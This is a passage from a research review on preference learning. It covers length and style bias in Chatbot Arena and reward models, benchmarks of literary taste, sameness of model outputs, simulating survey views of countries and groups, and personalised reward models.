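Reward models readily learn that people like long answers with headings and bullet points, but they are much worse at learning which of two competent stories readers will find more moving. Length and layout are easier to learn because a program can count them, raters tend to agree about them, and researchers can subtract their effect from a score. Little of this is true of taste in imagery, humour or emotional tone.

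### Subtracting length and layout

On the website Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the votes. In 2024 some of the rankings looked odd. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To find out whether style was responsible, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added it to the formula:

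P(A beats B) = sigmoid(skill gap + weights × feature differences)

The skill gap is the difference between the two models' scores. The features are the numbers of tokens, headings, lists and bold phrases in each answer. For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers by their total, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. It then put the features on a common scale and estimated the skills and weights together from the votes.

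Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Suppose model B's skill is 0.1 higher than model A's, but A's answer is two units longer on the common scale. A wins with probability sigmoid(−0.1 + 2 × 0.249), or about 60%. Without the length term, A's chance drops to 47.5%.

After this correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found a similar bias on another voting site. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought.

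Subtraction can also remove too much. A worked solution to a maths problem is longer than a bare answer and often better, so some of the effect that the formula attributes to length may come from the content. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and can't separate the two. The weights also don't suit every leaderboard. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site returned to the plain formula for its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently.

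Arena later added emojis and tone to the features, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a model to make fun of them. Whether a tone is good depends on the request, which is rarely true of the number of headings.

Developers can exploit these preferences. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 that ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users noticed the public release lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the submitted model was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The experimental version dropped in the rankings once LMArena controlled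 for emojis and tone.

### Correcting the reward model itself

Reward models pick up the same biases from preference data. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several of them by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold text.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them. It also found that attempts to remove length bias can go too far, so that a reward model scores a short wrong answer above a longer correct one.

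Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, correct several biases at once. They first measure each one, using a count for length and, where needed, a language model for qualities like tone or sycophancy. They then change the training penalty.

The first change makes the reward model learn more from pairs in which the shortcuts can't explain the choice. The method subtracts a margin from the gap between the two scores before calculating the penalty, and the margin is largest when the answers have similar length and tone. For example, a gap of 1 in favour of the chosen answer normally gives a penalty of 0.31. If the answers match on every shortcut and the margin is 0.5, the penalty rises to 0.47, which pushes the reward model to find some other difference between them. The second change penalises any correlation between the scores and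 the shortcuts across a batch of answers.

Ye and Zheng's team report that this made reward models more accurate on preference data unlike their training data. But a developer has to name a shortcut and be sure it is a fault before using the method to remove it. This is fairly easy for padding but harder for sentimental imagery, which some readers find tacky and others find touching.

### The ceiling on predicting taste

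Suppose that in every pair of texts, 70% of readers prefer one and 30% prefer the other. Two readers chosen at random both prefer the popular text with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both prefer the other with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree only 58% of the time.

A predictor with no information about the reader does best by always choosing the more popular text, which is right 70% of the time. More training data or a larger model won't raise this limit, so an accuracy of 68%, which would be poor on an arithmetic test, is close to the best possible here.

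A predictor can score higher when researchers compare its predictions with a majority vote than with individual readers' choices. If 70% of readers prefer one text in each pair, a predictor that always chooses that text matches the majority of three readers 78% of the time and the majority of 25 readers about 98% of the time. In both cases, 30% of individual readers still prefer the other text, so a high score against a majority vote is a poor measure of how many people would be happy with the predictor's choices.

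Different groups of readers can have quite different tastes. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert judges preferred human writing to that of a prompted AI model 82.7% of the time, but lay readers did so only 44.0%of the time. Lay readers often said they chose a text because it flowed well or was easy to follow.

In an audience of half experts and half lay readers, always choosing the human text would match 63% of readers' preferences. Choosing the AI text for lay readers instead would raise this to 69%, but requires knowing which group each reader belongs to. Knowing each reader's individual taste could raise it further.

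Experts and lay readers did agree about models fine-tuned on high-quality books. Experts preferred these models' writing to human writing 62.2% of the time, and lay readers 68.9%. A model can therefore learn to write prose that experts like, even though training it with a reward model based mainly on lay readers' votes might not teach it to.

### A test with the easy cues removed

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to test taste separately from correctness and length. Their dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, across eight genres, including poetry, fiction, advertising and functional documents.

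Two creative writing instructors drafted the tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them into full prompts. One task is to write a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, which the family now uses as a cupboard. Twenty models wrote five answers to each prompt. An automatic filter then removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt.

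Eleven trained raters, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3. A 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair entered the dataset only if at least two of three raters favoured the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts did not differ greatly in length.

The researchers then tested how often 21 models favoured the same text as the raters. Four were scalar reward models, the usual kind, which directly output a number. Three were reasoning reward models, which write out an argument before they choose. The other 14 were model judges. Random guessing would match the raters 50% of the time.

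| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath 7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | Reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | Reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1 Qwen2.5 7B | Reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The scalar reward models averaged 52.7% and the judges 53.9%, while the best reasoning reward model reached 81.8% in English. Ying and colleagues conclude that standard reward models mostly learn to detect errors, and that judging taste may require reasoning before scoring.

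### Do the tables support the conclusions?

The 81.8% is one model's score in one language. The three reasoning reward models average about 65% over both languages, 12 points above the scalar models rather than the 29 points that Ying and colleagues emphasise. The smaller DeepSeek-based model averaged 53.6%, below the scalar model RM-Mistral at 59.1%. Reasoning didn't reliably help the judges either. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese, while ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason at length, scored 68.7% and 62.5%.

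An average close to 50% also doesn't mean that every model was guessing. On 600 pairs, a model that guessed would score between 46% and 54% about 95% of the time. o3 scored 42.0%, which is below that range, so it probably had a consistent taste that differed from the raters'. Averaging scores like this with scores well above 50% gives a result near 50%, which makes all the models look as though they were guessing.

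In the English results, AceMath 7B, which Nvidia built for mathematics, and Skywork Gemma 27B have the same score to one decimal place in seven of the eight genres. This is very unlikely for two such different models and looks like a copying error. Leaving one of them out only changes the scalar average from 52.7% to 53.5%, but the claim that larger scalar models do no better would then depend mostly on the Chinese results.

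Some of the large differences between genres seem to come from very few pairs. AceMath scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry, which is 2 out of 11, and nearly all the other scores for Chinese poetry and scripts are also multiples of one eleventh. Ying and colleagues report at least 20 pairs per category, so it is unclear why the scores fit 11. With 11 pairs, random guessing would get between 2 and 9 right about 99% of the time, so a swing from 18% to 82% could be chance.

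The filters also left some measurable differences in length. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. The preferred texts' lengths also varied about three times as much. A useful check would be to test a program that always picks the longer text in the same pairs. If it were right 60% of the time, part of the best model's success could come from length.

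Some rejected texts may also have had faults that take little literary judgement to spot. The median rejected Chinese text scored 1, a grade the guidelines allow for text in the wrong language or with a subheading on every paragraph.

Most of the scalar models did badly even with these extra clues. But the evidence that reasoning is the solution comes largely from one strong model. It is also hard to tell how far 81.8% is from the best achievable score without knowing how often a new expert would agree with the dataset's choices.

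The results can't show whether Chinese and English readers have different tastes, because the prompts followed different writing conventions and different people rated the answers. Comparing the two cultures would require readers from both to judge the same texts, in good translations where necessary.

Ying and colleagues criticise two other tests of creative writing. They object that LitBench uses Reddit upvotes to measure quality, since upvotes also depend on popularity and timing, and that WritingBench mixes creative and functional tasks. Their own dataset also mixes the two, since it includes meeting minutes and product manuals.

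### Newer judges and divided readers

WritingPreferenceBench mostly tested models from 2025. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 60 pairs of stories, each with one by a reasoning model and one by a standard model of the same family. A model judge scored the reasoning model's story higher for psychological depth in 59 pairs, but seven human readers preferred that story overall in only 55.2% of their 420 votes. In the 20 pairs from DeepSeek's models, the judge chose the reasoning model's story 19 times, while the readers leaned towards the standard model's.

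Individual readers chose the reasoning model's stories between 36.7% and 80.0% of the time. Each reader cast 60 votes, so the lowest figure could just barely be due to chance, but the highest could not. A developer who used this judge to label preference data would turn a slight preference among divided readers into a nearly universal rule.

*CLIN* (2026), a study of short Persian literary texts, similarly found that none of the models it tested matched human raters well on how attractive or emotional a text was. On overall creativity and emotion, the models agreed with people even less when another model had written the text.

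A model's taste as a judge and its own writing can also change separately. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), models at different stages of training wrote very short stories and judged stories from another model family. Post-training made the models' writing more predictable, but barely changed how much they favoured predictable writing as judges.

### What if all the answers are alike?

Predictable writing gives raters little to choose between, the same problem Zhang and colleagues found with values. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' answers are. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations and had each of 25 models answer 100 of them 50 times. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

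When the same model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. When the models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

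As a baseline for these numbers, pairs of random answers to different requests had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, but two answers about phone cases will be more alike than that however original they are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared answers that gave different ideas for the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs were above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The models converge, but much less than the first baseline suggests.

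Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the original description of the time metaphors as two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. When they had Claude Fable 5 label 2,150 of the original team's answers, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% mentioned weaving. Jiang and colleagues' current version describes the clusters more cautiously, as two visible regions of a plot. Neither team has a reliable human comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might repeat one another nearly as often as the models do.

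Jiang and colleagues also studied judging, collecting 31,250 human ratings and preferences, with 25 people assessing each item. Scores from reward models and model judges matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that models are poorly calibrated to differences in taste.

Part of the drop is probably a statistical effect. If a set of answers has average ratings from 1 to 5, small errors in a judge's scores hardly affect their order. If all the averages lie between 3.4 and 3.6, the same errors can change the order completely. The correlation would then fall even if the judge were no worse at assessing each answer. A more direct test would be to have the judge predict how the 25 votes split. For a contested pair, a prediction of 13 to 12 would be more accurate than a confident choice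 of the winner.

As in Zhang and colleagues' work, prompts can make the candidates more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, with and without instructions such as to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Under the most effective instructions, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a model could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers were too hard to classify. Developers who collect preference data this way would still need to check that readers are choosing between different ideas rather than between two unusual descriptions of the same idea, such as a river.

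## Can a model represent the views of a country or a group?

Suppose a charity wants to know roughly how Jordanians would answer a survey before it pays for interviews. The easiest method is to tell a model to answer as a Jordanian. With more effort, the charity could train a model on survey answers or combine several models trained on different communities. A government could pay for a national model.

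### Naming the country in the prompt

Later studies of cultural prompting build on a test by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They put ten survey questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They told each model to answer first as an average human being, then as an average human being born and living in a particular country. Of the 112 countries and territories in the surveys, they used the 107 with valid answers to every question. They then used the models' answers and the survey answers to place each model and country on the Inglehart-Welzel map.

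Naming a country in the prompt moved GPT-4o closer to that country's real position for 71% of countries, GPT-4 for 78% and GPT-4-turbo for 81%. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. Its average distance across countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57, which is still about the distance between its default position and Uruguay's.

When GPT-4o was prompted to answer as a Finn, the distance between its answers and those of real Finns rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Some increase was likely, since its default answers already matched Finland so well that almost any change would make them worse. But the prompted answers ended up as far from those of real Finns as the default answers were from those of the average country. Using cultural prompting for every country will therefore make the answers worse for some of the countries where they were best.

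### Does the local language help?

In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested cultural prompting in two languages. They gave Hofstede's 24-question survey to two DeepSeek models and four OpenAI models, in English and in simplified Chinese. In each language, the prompt named the United States, China or no country. Each model completed the survey 20 times under each of the six conditions, for a total of 17,280 answers.

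They then added up the differences between a model's scores and a country's published scores on the six cultural dimensions. The table shows this distance averaged over the six models.

| Prompt | Distance from the US | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 109 | 225 |
| Chinese, no country | 145 | 191 |
| English, naming that country | 114 | 158 |
| Chinese, naming that country | 143 | 177 |

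On average, the models came closest to China when the prompt was in English and named China, but GPT-4.1 came closest when the prompt was in Chinese and named no country. Both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China under all six prompts. Later DeepSeek models gave strongly pro-China political answers, but these findings are compatible, because a model can praise China's system of government and still answer questions about everyday values more as Americans do.

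The distances between models and countries are less reliable than the comparison between prompts. Luther and Brown shifted the models' scores on each dimension so that the range across all models and prompts was centred on 50. A model's distance from a country therefore depends partly on which other models were in the study, and countries with scores near 50 tend to appear closer to the models.

### Training on survey answers

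Fine-tuning goes further, by changing the model itself. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on 3,229 Pew questions, with the answers of 22 American groups. The model reads a question and the name of a group, such as people living in the South, and gives a probability for each answer option. Training reduces this penalty, averaged over all the questions and groups:

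penalty = Σ p(a) × ln( p(a) / m(a) )

Here p(a) is the share of the group that chose answer a, m(a) is the model's probability for that answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match.

The penalty is largest when a model assigns almost no probability to an answer that people do give. Suppose a group splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three options. A prediction of 50%, 30% and 20% and a prediction of 90%, 9% and 1% both put a fifth of the answers in the wrong place. But the penalty is about 0.09 for the first and 0.21 for the second, because the second gives the least common answer only 1%.

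With prompting alone, Llama 2 7B's answers to Pew questions that were not in the training data had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.173 from the groups' answers. This was only slightly better than the 0.178 from giving every option the same probability. Training reduced the distance to 0.106. For the larger Llama 3 70B, it fell from 0.138 to 0.094. Suh and colleagues report reductions of 32% to 46% across their four models, but their published averages give 32% to 40%. The gains were similar on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

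The training also improved predictions for groups outside the training data. None of the 22 training groups was defined by age, but predictions for age groups improved nearly as much as predictions for those 22. The trained model's predictions for a given level of education were also closest to the answers of people with similar schooling, so the model used the group's name and had not only learned what Americans say in general.

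The views of countries are harder to represent. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same penalty to train seven models on World Values Survey answers from 46 countries. They then tested the models on other countries, other questions or both. As a control, they replaced the country in the prompt with a random one. The table shows the results for the chat version of Llama 3 8B. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

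| Test | Before training | After training | After training, random country |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries not in training, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| African countries not in training, new questions | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |

New questions were harder than new countries. Between three quarters and nine tenths of the improvement remained when the prompt named the wrong country (last column), so this model had mostly learned how people in any country spread their answers over a survey's options. The country accounted for more of the improvement in the base version, but on new questions in familiar countries that version improved only from 0.749 to 0.770.

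Cao and colleagues also found that, both before and after training, every model's predictions varied less from country to country than the real answers did. They advise against using such models to simulate surveys for now. The trained models can only predict survey answers, so the study doesn't show whether this training would improve the advice an assistant gives to a Nigerian user.

### Consulting several community models

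*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system that leaves the main model unchanged and has it consult smaller ones. The researchers trained six community models on news and social media from the left, centre and right, most of it American. Each writes a comment on the user's question, and the main model uses the comments differently for each kind of pluralism:

- For Overton pluralism, it summarises all the comments in one answer.
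- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best fits the perspective the user named and bases its answer on that.
- For distributional pluralism, it reads each comment separately and gives a probability for every answer option. The system then averages these probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population.

The system helped with all three. Its summaries covered more of the relevant values than those of the best alternative. ChatGPT's accuracy at naming the most common answer in a given American group rose from 53.1% to 56.4%, and Llama 2 13B's rose from 44.8% to 50.8%. Answer distributions also moved closer to those of most countries tested, by 25.8% for the United States but only 9.3% for Nigeria. With the base version of Llama 2 13B, the distance from Nigeria's distribution grew from 0.274 to 0.296.

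This is unsurprising because the communities were mainly American. When the researchers added a model trained on descriptions of African culture, the distance from Nigeria and Kenya fell by an average of 6.7%. Adding an Asian model reduced the distance from Japan and India by 5.2%. With this design, a developer can add a missing community without retraining everything else.

Giving a community its own model doesn't guarantee that the final answer will include its views. On average, the final answer reflected only about half of the community models' comments, and a third of its sentences contained material that none of the comments had supplied. The main model's own tendencies also shape the answer.

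The system also did badly when Suh and colleagues tested it on American survey distributions. It was better than simple prompting at picking a group's most common answer, but its distance from the full distribution was 0.285, much larger than if it had given every option the same probability. They attribute this partly to the chat model that combines the comments, since such models tend to put nearly all their probability on one option. Averaging over communities doesn't help much if each distribution being averaged is far too confident.

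### Models built for one country or region

There is little good evidence that a national model represents its country better. Luther and Brown describe the results of attempts in Sweden and Japan as limited, and their findings on DeepSeek show that having a Chinese developer doesn't ensure that a model answers surveys as Chinese people do. Training on the right material is more promising. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), CultureLLM, a project that fine-tunes models for particular cultures, outperformed GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro by about 8% to 9% on cultural tasks and rivalled GPT-4. These comparison models are old, and the result concerns fine-tuning an existing model, which is much cheaper than building one.

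### One voice for a whole group

*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 people in the United States. The study covered 16 identities, including Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they thought a member of another group would. The models answered each question 100 times for each identity.

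When models were asked to describe life as a member of a particular group, their answers often resembled outsiders' imitations more than members' own answers. Across four models and six measures of similarity, this was true in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The effect did not appear on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

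Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson trace the problem to the training text, which rarely records who wrote it. Sighted writers may use a phrase like "a blind person" at least as often as blind writers do. Replacing "a Black man" in the prompt with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to what Black participants had written about themselves.

The models' answers were also too uniform. On a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three points. Increasing GPT-4's randomness didn't solve this, because its text became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's. These models date from 2023, but pretraining still uses the objective that the researchers blame, which rewards the most likely text.

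### Exaggerated or flattened differences?

Researchers disagree about whether models make groups look too different or too similar. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that models exaggerated the differences. They gave four models people's demographic traits and had them predict answers to American and international surveys. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the models' answers. More capable models don't necessarily exaggerate less, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

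The share of variation explained by group membership can rise even when a model gets every group's average right. Suppose the averages of two equally large groups differ by 0.4 points, and the variance within each group is 0.96. Group membership then explains 4% of the variation. If a model reproduces both averages but has a variance of only 0.04 within each group, membership explains 50%. A model that understates the variation within groups can therefore seem to exaggerate the differences between them.

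The group averages also moved apart. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically 2.3 times its real size on the American questions and 2.5 times on the international ones. Small samples probably inflated these figures. Chen and colleagues had only about 100 simulated people per question, and with seven categories of political views, chance alone would make politics seem to explain about 6% of the variation, which is too little to account for the 67%.

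Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found the opposite. They gave 11 open-weight models eight of a real person's earlier survey answers and 15 facts about that person. Differences between groups in the models' answers were typically about a fifth of their real size. The models reproduced 76% of the differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in attitudes. They also reversed some differences. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for ensuring an adequate retirement income, but seven models put atheists higher.

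The amount of other information in the prompt may explain the conflict. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this most directly, by varying the description while keeping the models and questions the same. It measured how far the models' answers for each country diverged from the international average, as a percentage of the real divergence. When the prompt gave only a country, the result was between 184% and 501%. When the prompt added a detailed invented personality, beliefs and lifestyle, the result was between 14% and 59%.

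These percentages grow roughly with the square of the differences. Making the real differences 1.5 times as large raised the score to between 231% and 254%. Taking square roots makes the results easier to compare with those of the other studies, though the measures aren't identical.

| Information in the prompt | Differences between groups (real size = 1) |
|---|---|
| Country only (Chae and colleagues) | 1.4 to 2.2 |
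| Five to seven demographic traits (Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 2.3 to 2.5 |
| Country and a detailed invented person (Chae and colleagues) | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 15 real traits and eight real answers (Wang, Shan and Ku) | 0.2 |

If a prompt describes a person only by their country, the model is likely to answer with a stereotype. Once the prompt also describes hobbies and beliefs, the country has less influence. Chae and colleagues caution that they didn't match the invented details to each country, which may partly explain why the differences between countries shrank. But Wang, Shan and Ku used real details and found even smaller differences, so mismatched details are probably not the only cause.

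Ordinary accuracy scores hardly reflect this problem. The detailed descriptions matched each country's answers best on most measures, even though they erased the most variation between countries. In the World Values Survey data, replacing every country's real answers with the international average would add an error only 9% as large as a typical model's. Choosing the most accurate method could therefore easily mean choosing the one that makes India and Germany look alike. The divergence score can also miss errors, because it would still be 100% if a model swapped India's and Germany's answers.

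### What better data can fix

Much of the missing information is already in the surveys. Wang, Shan and Ku fitted an ordinary statistical model, a logistic regression, to other people's answers to each question. It received the same facts and earlier answers as the language models. It recovered 74% of the typical size of group differences in one survey and 55% in the other, compared with 21% for the language models in both. It also reproduced 77% of the differences in attitudes. In Chen and colleagues' international data, looking up the most common answer among similar people predicted individuals' answers correctly 38.8% of the time, while no language model exceeded 28%.

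Both methods need people's answers to the question being asked, so they can't help with a question nobody has asked yet. A language model would be most useful for such questions, but Cao and colleagues found fine-tuning weakest on them. More data should help, but slowly. Suh and colleagues estimate that a dataset 25 times as large would reduce the distance between one model's answers and those of American groups from 0.096 to 0.07, while two samples of the same people would differ by only about 0.03.

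Fine-tuning may also fail to fix the unusual combinations of opinions that Libovický found in models' answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites research in which neither detailed personas nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations between World Values Survey answers.

The charity could first test a method on questions that Jordanians have already answered, comparing its predictions with their answers separately for each religious group, age group and region. For new questions, Wang, Shan and Ku suggest interviewing a small number of people and using their answers to correct the model's predictions. This costs more than prompting alone, but much less than a full survey.

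## How can a model learn one person's preferences?

A model can also try to learn what a single user wants, whatever their country or group. The simplest way to describe this mathematically is to give each user u a personal reward:

r_u(y) = w_u · f(y)

Here f(y) lists the features of answer y, and w_u lists how much the user cares about each one. The dot means we multiply each feature by its weight and add the results. Suppose the features are warmth and brevity, in that order. Answer 1 scores (0.9, 0.2), so it is warm but long, and answer 2 scores (0.3, 0.8). Ana cares mostly about warmth and Ben mostly about brevity. The Bradley-Terry formula turns their rewards into the probabilities in the last column.

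| User | Weights | Reward for answer 1 | Reward for answer 2 | Chance of preferring answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (2, 0.5) | 1.9 | 1.0 | 71% |
| Ben | (0.5, 2) | 0.85 | 1.75 | 29% |
| Average of the two | (1.25, 1.25) | 1.375 | 1.375 | 50% |

A reward model with the average weights would show no preference, although Ana and Ben each have a clear one.

A developer can't observe Ana's weights directly, only which answer she chose. She may have chosen it for its warmth or because she dislikes short replies. Even if she chose between these two answers a thousand times, her choices would show only how much more she cares about warmth than brevity, because one answer scores 0.6 higher on warmth and the other scores 0.6 higher on brevity. To learn each weight separately, the developer would need her choices between other pairs, such as two equally long answers that differ in warmth.

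### Notes in the prompt

Kirk and colleagues note that most assistants on the market personalise by adding text about the user to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. The text can be a request the user wrote, such as "keep it short", facts like their age and job, or a memory, which is a list of notes from earlier conversations. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) imitated ChatGPT's memory by having a model write one to five insights about the user after each interaction and putting the whole list in the prompt.

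Such notes work with any model, and users can read and correct them if the product allows it. But many people struggle to write good instructions, and some don't know what they prefer until they see it.

A user's history can also make an answer worse. *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (2026) describes a training method that compares answers based on the history with one that ignores it. The model gets more reward for using the history only when this improves the answer, so it can learn to ignore history that doesn't help.

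### A profile inferred from past choices

SynthesizeMe, the method that Ryan and colleagues propose, writes the notes from a user's choices between answers. It has three steps:

1. A language model guesses which of two answers the user preferred and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong guess. It repeats this ten times with different subsets of the choices, and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some choices it had held back.
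2. The model turns these explanations into a short written persona, for example of someone who values balanced perspectives.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the method searches for the past choices that are most useful as examples. The persona and these examples then go into the prompt of a model judge.

A developer can read the persona, and can write it with one model and use it with another. To check the personas' accuracy, Ryan and colleagues compared them with what participants had said they wanted from an AI system. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote the personas, GPT-4o-mini rated 56.1% of them a strong match for their own user. It also rated about 46% to 47% of personas a strong match for a random other user. Many of the personas must therefore have been fairly generic. Common themes included "analytical depth" and "structured information", which would suit a lot of people.

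### A learned vector for each user

Some preferences are hard to put into words. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, store them as numbers instead. Their method, P-DPO, gives each user a vector that goes in front of the prompt, much as if it were ten extra tokens. Training adjusts the language model and the vectors together, directly on the users' choices and without a separate reward model. The penalty for each choice has two parts:

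penalty = −α ln P(chosen answer, given the user's vector) − (1 − α) ln P(chosen answer, given a generic vector)

P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, where an answer's reward depends on how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts of the penalty. Suppose α is 0.5, and the model gives Ana's choice a probability of 71% with her own vector and 50% with the generic one. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.34 and 0.69, so the penalty is their average, about 0.52.

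Everyone's choices train the generic vector, so it captures what users have in common. The model also falls back on it for unknown users. They get roughly what ordinary training on pooled preferences would give them, adjusted for anything they have written about themselves.

In one test, Li and colleagues took ten people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and replaced their choices with artificial ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. After training, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. Li and colleagues count this as a success, since an empty summary has the highest reward for someone who always picks the shorter one. But this approach would fail real readers, because someone who prefers 30 words to 60 still wants a summary, and the choices contained no information about how short was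 too short.

With data from real PRISM participants, P-DPO beat ordinary training in 62% to 66% of comparisons. But there were only 76 comparisons, and GPT-4o stood in for the users. A tie also counted as a win for both models, so two equally good models could each have scored above 50%.

### Shared components, mixed for each user

Ana's weights are useful only if the developer has already found the right features. Two methods learn the features from everyone's choices and then fit a few numbers for each person. The idea comes from recommendation systems, which predict what someone will think of a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes.

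*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a set of reward functions shared across users and models each user's reward as a weighted average of them. The functions have no labels such as "warmth" or "brevity", and they may not correspond to any quality that has a name. For a new user, the method keeps the functions fixed and fits only the weights.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) uses an older idea from psychology, that each user has an ideal point and prefers whichever answer lies closer to it. Under the simple reward above, Ana always wants more warmth, but with an ideal point she can want an answer to be friendly without gushing. If her ideal warmth is 0.6, she prefers an answer at 0.5 to one at 0.9.

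PAL makes each user's ideal point a weighted average of a few prototypes that all users share. If one prototype is at (0.9, 0.3) and another is at (0.1, 0.7), a user with a weight of three quarters on the first and one quarter on the second has an ideal point of (0.7, 0.4). In practice, PAL also learns the space in which it measures distances, so its axes needn't have such simple meanings.

Either method can find useful components only if the users differ. If everyone weighted warmth and brevity equally, their choices would reveal only the sum of the two. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies mathematically when the data are diverse enough to identify the parts of a shared reward that affect decisions.

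Many preference datasets aren't very diverse, partly by design. Developers often give labellers strict rules and keep the ones who agree with the researchers. Chen and Rege's team examined one image dataset in which different people judging the same pair disagreed only about 6% of the time. On real comparisons of summaries, PAL predicted the preferred summary 59.3% of the time with one prototype and 59.5% with ten, so personalisation added almost nothing.

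### Learning how to adapt

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the shared reward functions but change how the method finds a new user's weights. Their approach, Meta Reward Modeling, is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model to learn new tasks from a few examples.

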